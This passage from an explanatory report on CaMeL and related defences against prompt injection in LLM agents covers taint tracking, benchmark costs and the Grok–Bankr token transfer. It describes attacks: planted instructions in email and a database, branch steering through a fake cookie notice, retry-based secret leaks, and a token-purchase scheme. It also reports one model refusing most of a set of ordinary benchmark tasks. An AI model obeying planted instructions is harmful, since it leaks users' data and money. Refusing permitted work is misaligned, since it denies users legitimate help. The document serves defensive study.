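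The interpreter then runs the program, fetching the email and labeling its text as untrusted. When the quarantined model returns an address, the interpreter records that the address came from the email. Before sending the reminder, it applies a policy that permits mail only to trusted recipients. It sends the reminder if the user's settings list Bob's address, and it can ask the user if the address is unknown.

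An instruction in the email to forward every invoice has no effect, because the program contains no step that forwards invoices. The attacker can still change the address, but the policy checks it. CaMeL therefore does not depend on either model recognising an attack.

CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before any tool runs. One of their rules for payments is

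AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path through the program", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted data. A value computed from several others takes the label of the least trusted one, so an attacker can't make his address look safe by having the program combine it with the user's words. If a program breaks the rule, the checker returns the path that breaks it, and the privileged model can try to repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

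The payment rule is so strict that an assistant could not pay an emailed invoice if it took the recipient and amount from the email, even when the user had asked it to pay. The developer would have to add an exception, for example by letting the user approve both details.

### What CaMeL costs

The main drawback is that the privileged model must plan before it sees any data. When one file refers to another, an ordinary agent can read the first and then open the second, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it.

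*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback on two sets of tasks, with no attacks. In both, a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL. AssetOpsBench covers managing industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo covers office work, banking, messaging and travel.

| Model | AssetOpsBench tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
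|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5%, 82.1% | 86.6%, 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4%, 67.0% | 69.1%, 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2%, 64.3% | 78.4%, 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9%, 55.4% | 76.3%, 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3%, 20.5% | 27.8%, 13.4% |

On AssetOpsBench, the average loss was 21.6 percentage points. Stronger models tended to lose less, so the loss may shrink as models improve, although Fable 5 still lost 21.4 points. Fable 5's low scores on MultiAgentDojo are partly misleading because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the other 45, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

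These figures don't include the effect of security policies, because the researchers ran CaMeL without them. Without policies, CaMeL stops planted text from adding steps to the plan, but doesn't stop the agent from sending a document to an address the attacker has substituted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the policy checks halves the share of banking tasks that CaMeL completes on AgentDojo. An agent that handles payments needs those checks, so its developer should expect it to complete fewer tasks.

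Agents that operate a computer through its screen also lose much of their performance, because the plan has to allow in advance for pop-ups and unexpected pages. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for such agents and reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure seems to come from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection. The protected version completed 57% of them in at least one of five tries, but only 28% on the first try. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the unprotected agent.

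Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs make a similar trade-off, gaining security by preventing agents from taking on arbitrary tasks. This is reasonable for an agent with one job, but a general assistant is attractive because it can do jobs nobody planned for.

### Weaknesses in CaMeL and later repairs

*SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that CaMeL assumes the request is trustworthy and the policies are written correctly. Steps that the policies allow individually may still do harm in combination. Willison worries about any system that expects users to think about security policies, because he finds this hard himself after two decades of work on application security.

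Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One occurs when a program skips a step. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program actually makes that change. If the balance is high, the variable stays true and counts as public, so CaMeL lets the program email it to anyone, even though it reveals that the balance is not low.

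The other leak comes from letting the agent retry after a policy blocks it. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it. An attacker would probably struggle to exploit either leak, because the attack needs a suitable program and the attacker can't directly instruct the model that writes it. Still, the leaks are a problem because the system's main attraction is its guarantees.

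Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which every value carries a label and a computer has checked the proof that the labels work. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks with its own checks on. This suggests that tracking data doesn't have to halve the number of tasks an agent completes, though the result covers only one set of tasks.

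CaMeL can also fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator copied it into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the message as a request from its user. The notification agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

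Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, which must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On MultiAgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases on average without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and in none with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the attacks were probably not very demanding. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

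Multi-CaMeL still lets an attacker influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their example, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. They tried checking the page's code and consulting a second model, but some of their attacks got past both.

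### The controls applied to the Grok transfer

On 4 May 2026, Bankr transferred 3 billion DRB because Grok's account had posted an order. The table covers each control separately and assumes the attacker could not change it. The amounts are based on the $174,000 estimate.

| Control | Effect on the transfer | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Credential vault | None. The attacker took no key, and Grok never had one | Very little, apart from setting it up |
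| Short-lived credentials | None. Bankr could still get a valid signature for each order | Some extra work to renew them |
| Read-only wallet | Bankr refuses the transfer | No trades or payments, though fees still come in |
| Approved-recipient list | Bankr refuses the transfer, because the attacker's address is not on the list | The owner has to approve each new recipient first |
| $1,000 daily cap | The loss is at most $1,000 a day, so emptying the wallet takes 174 days | The owner has to split large payments or raise the cap |
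| Outbound allow-list of sites | None. X and Base would both be on the list | Little for Bankr, which has to reach only known services |
| Confirmation outside X | The payment waits for a person who can refuse it | A delay for each payment. Grok's wallet had no administrator, so it could pay nobody |
| Ignoring orders in public replies | Removes the path the attacker used | Users can no longer trade by replying to a post |
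| CaMeL inside Bankr | None if Bankr treats Grok's post as the trusted request | Fewer completed tasks, and policies to write and maintain |

CryptoSlate also names recipient lists, spending limits and human confirmation as controls that would have changed the outcome at the point of payment. Each has a gap that the table omits. A recipient list covers transfers, but Bankr also buys crypto tokens on request. An attacker could create a nearly worthless token, get Grok to order a large purchase of it, and then sell his own holdings for the money that the purchase brought into the market. The owner would therefore also need a list of permitted tokens or a spending limit that counts purchases.

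Confirmation works only if it comes through a channel the attacker can't influence. If Bankr had asked Grok's account to confirm the payment in a reply on X, the attacker might have got Grok to post the confirmation too.

CaMeL fails here because it assumes that orders come from a trusted user. If Bankr accepts Grok's post as its own user's request, the amount and any recipient named in it count as trusted, and even the strict payment rule in CaMeLoT allows the transfer. The rule would block the transfer if Bankr labelled Grok's posts as untrusted, but a developer who knew to do that could simply have Bankr ignore orders from Grok. Multi-CaMeL's separate channels would help only if both companies adopted them, because a post on X does not record where each part of its text came from.

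The drawbacks of blocking orders depend on whose wallet is affected. Many Bankr users chose the service so that they could trade by posting, and banning orders in replies would take away much of that ability. Blocking only Grok's posts would not have affected those users, and the main loss would have been any new crypto tokens that people got Grok to launch.
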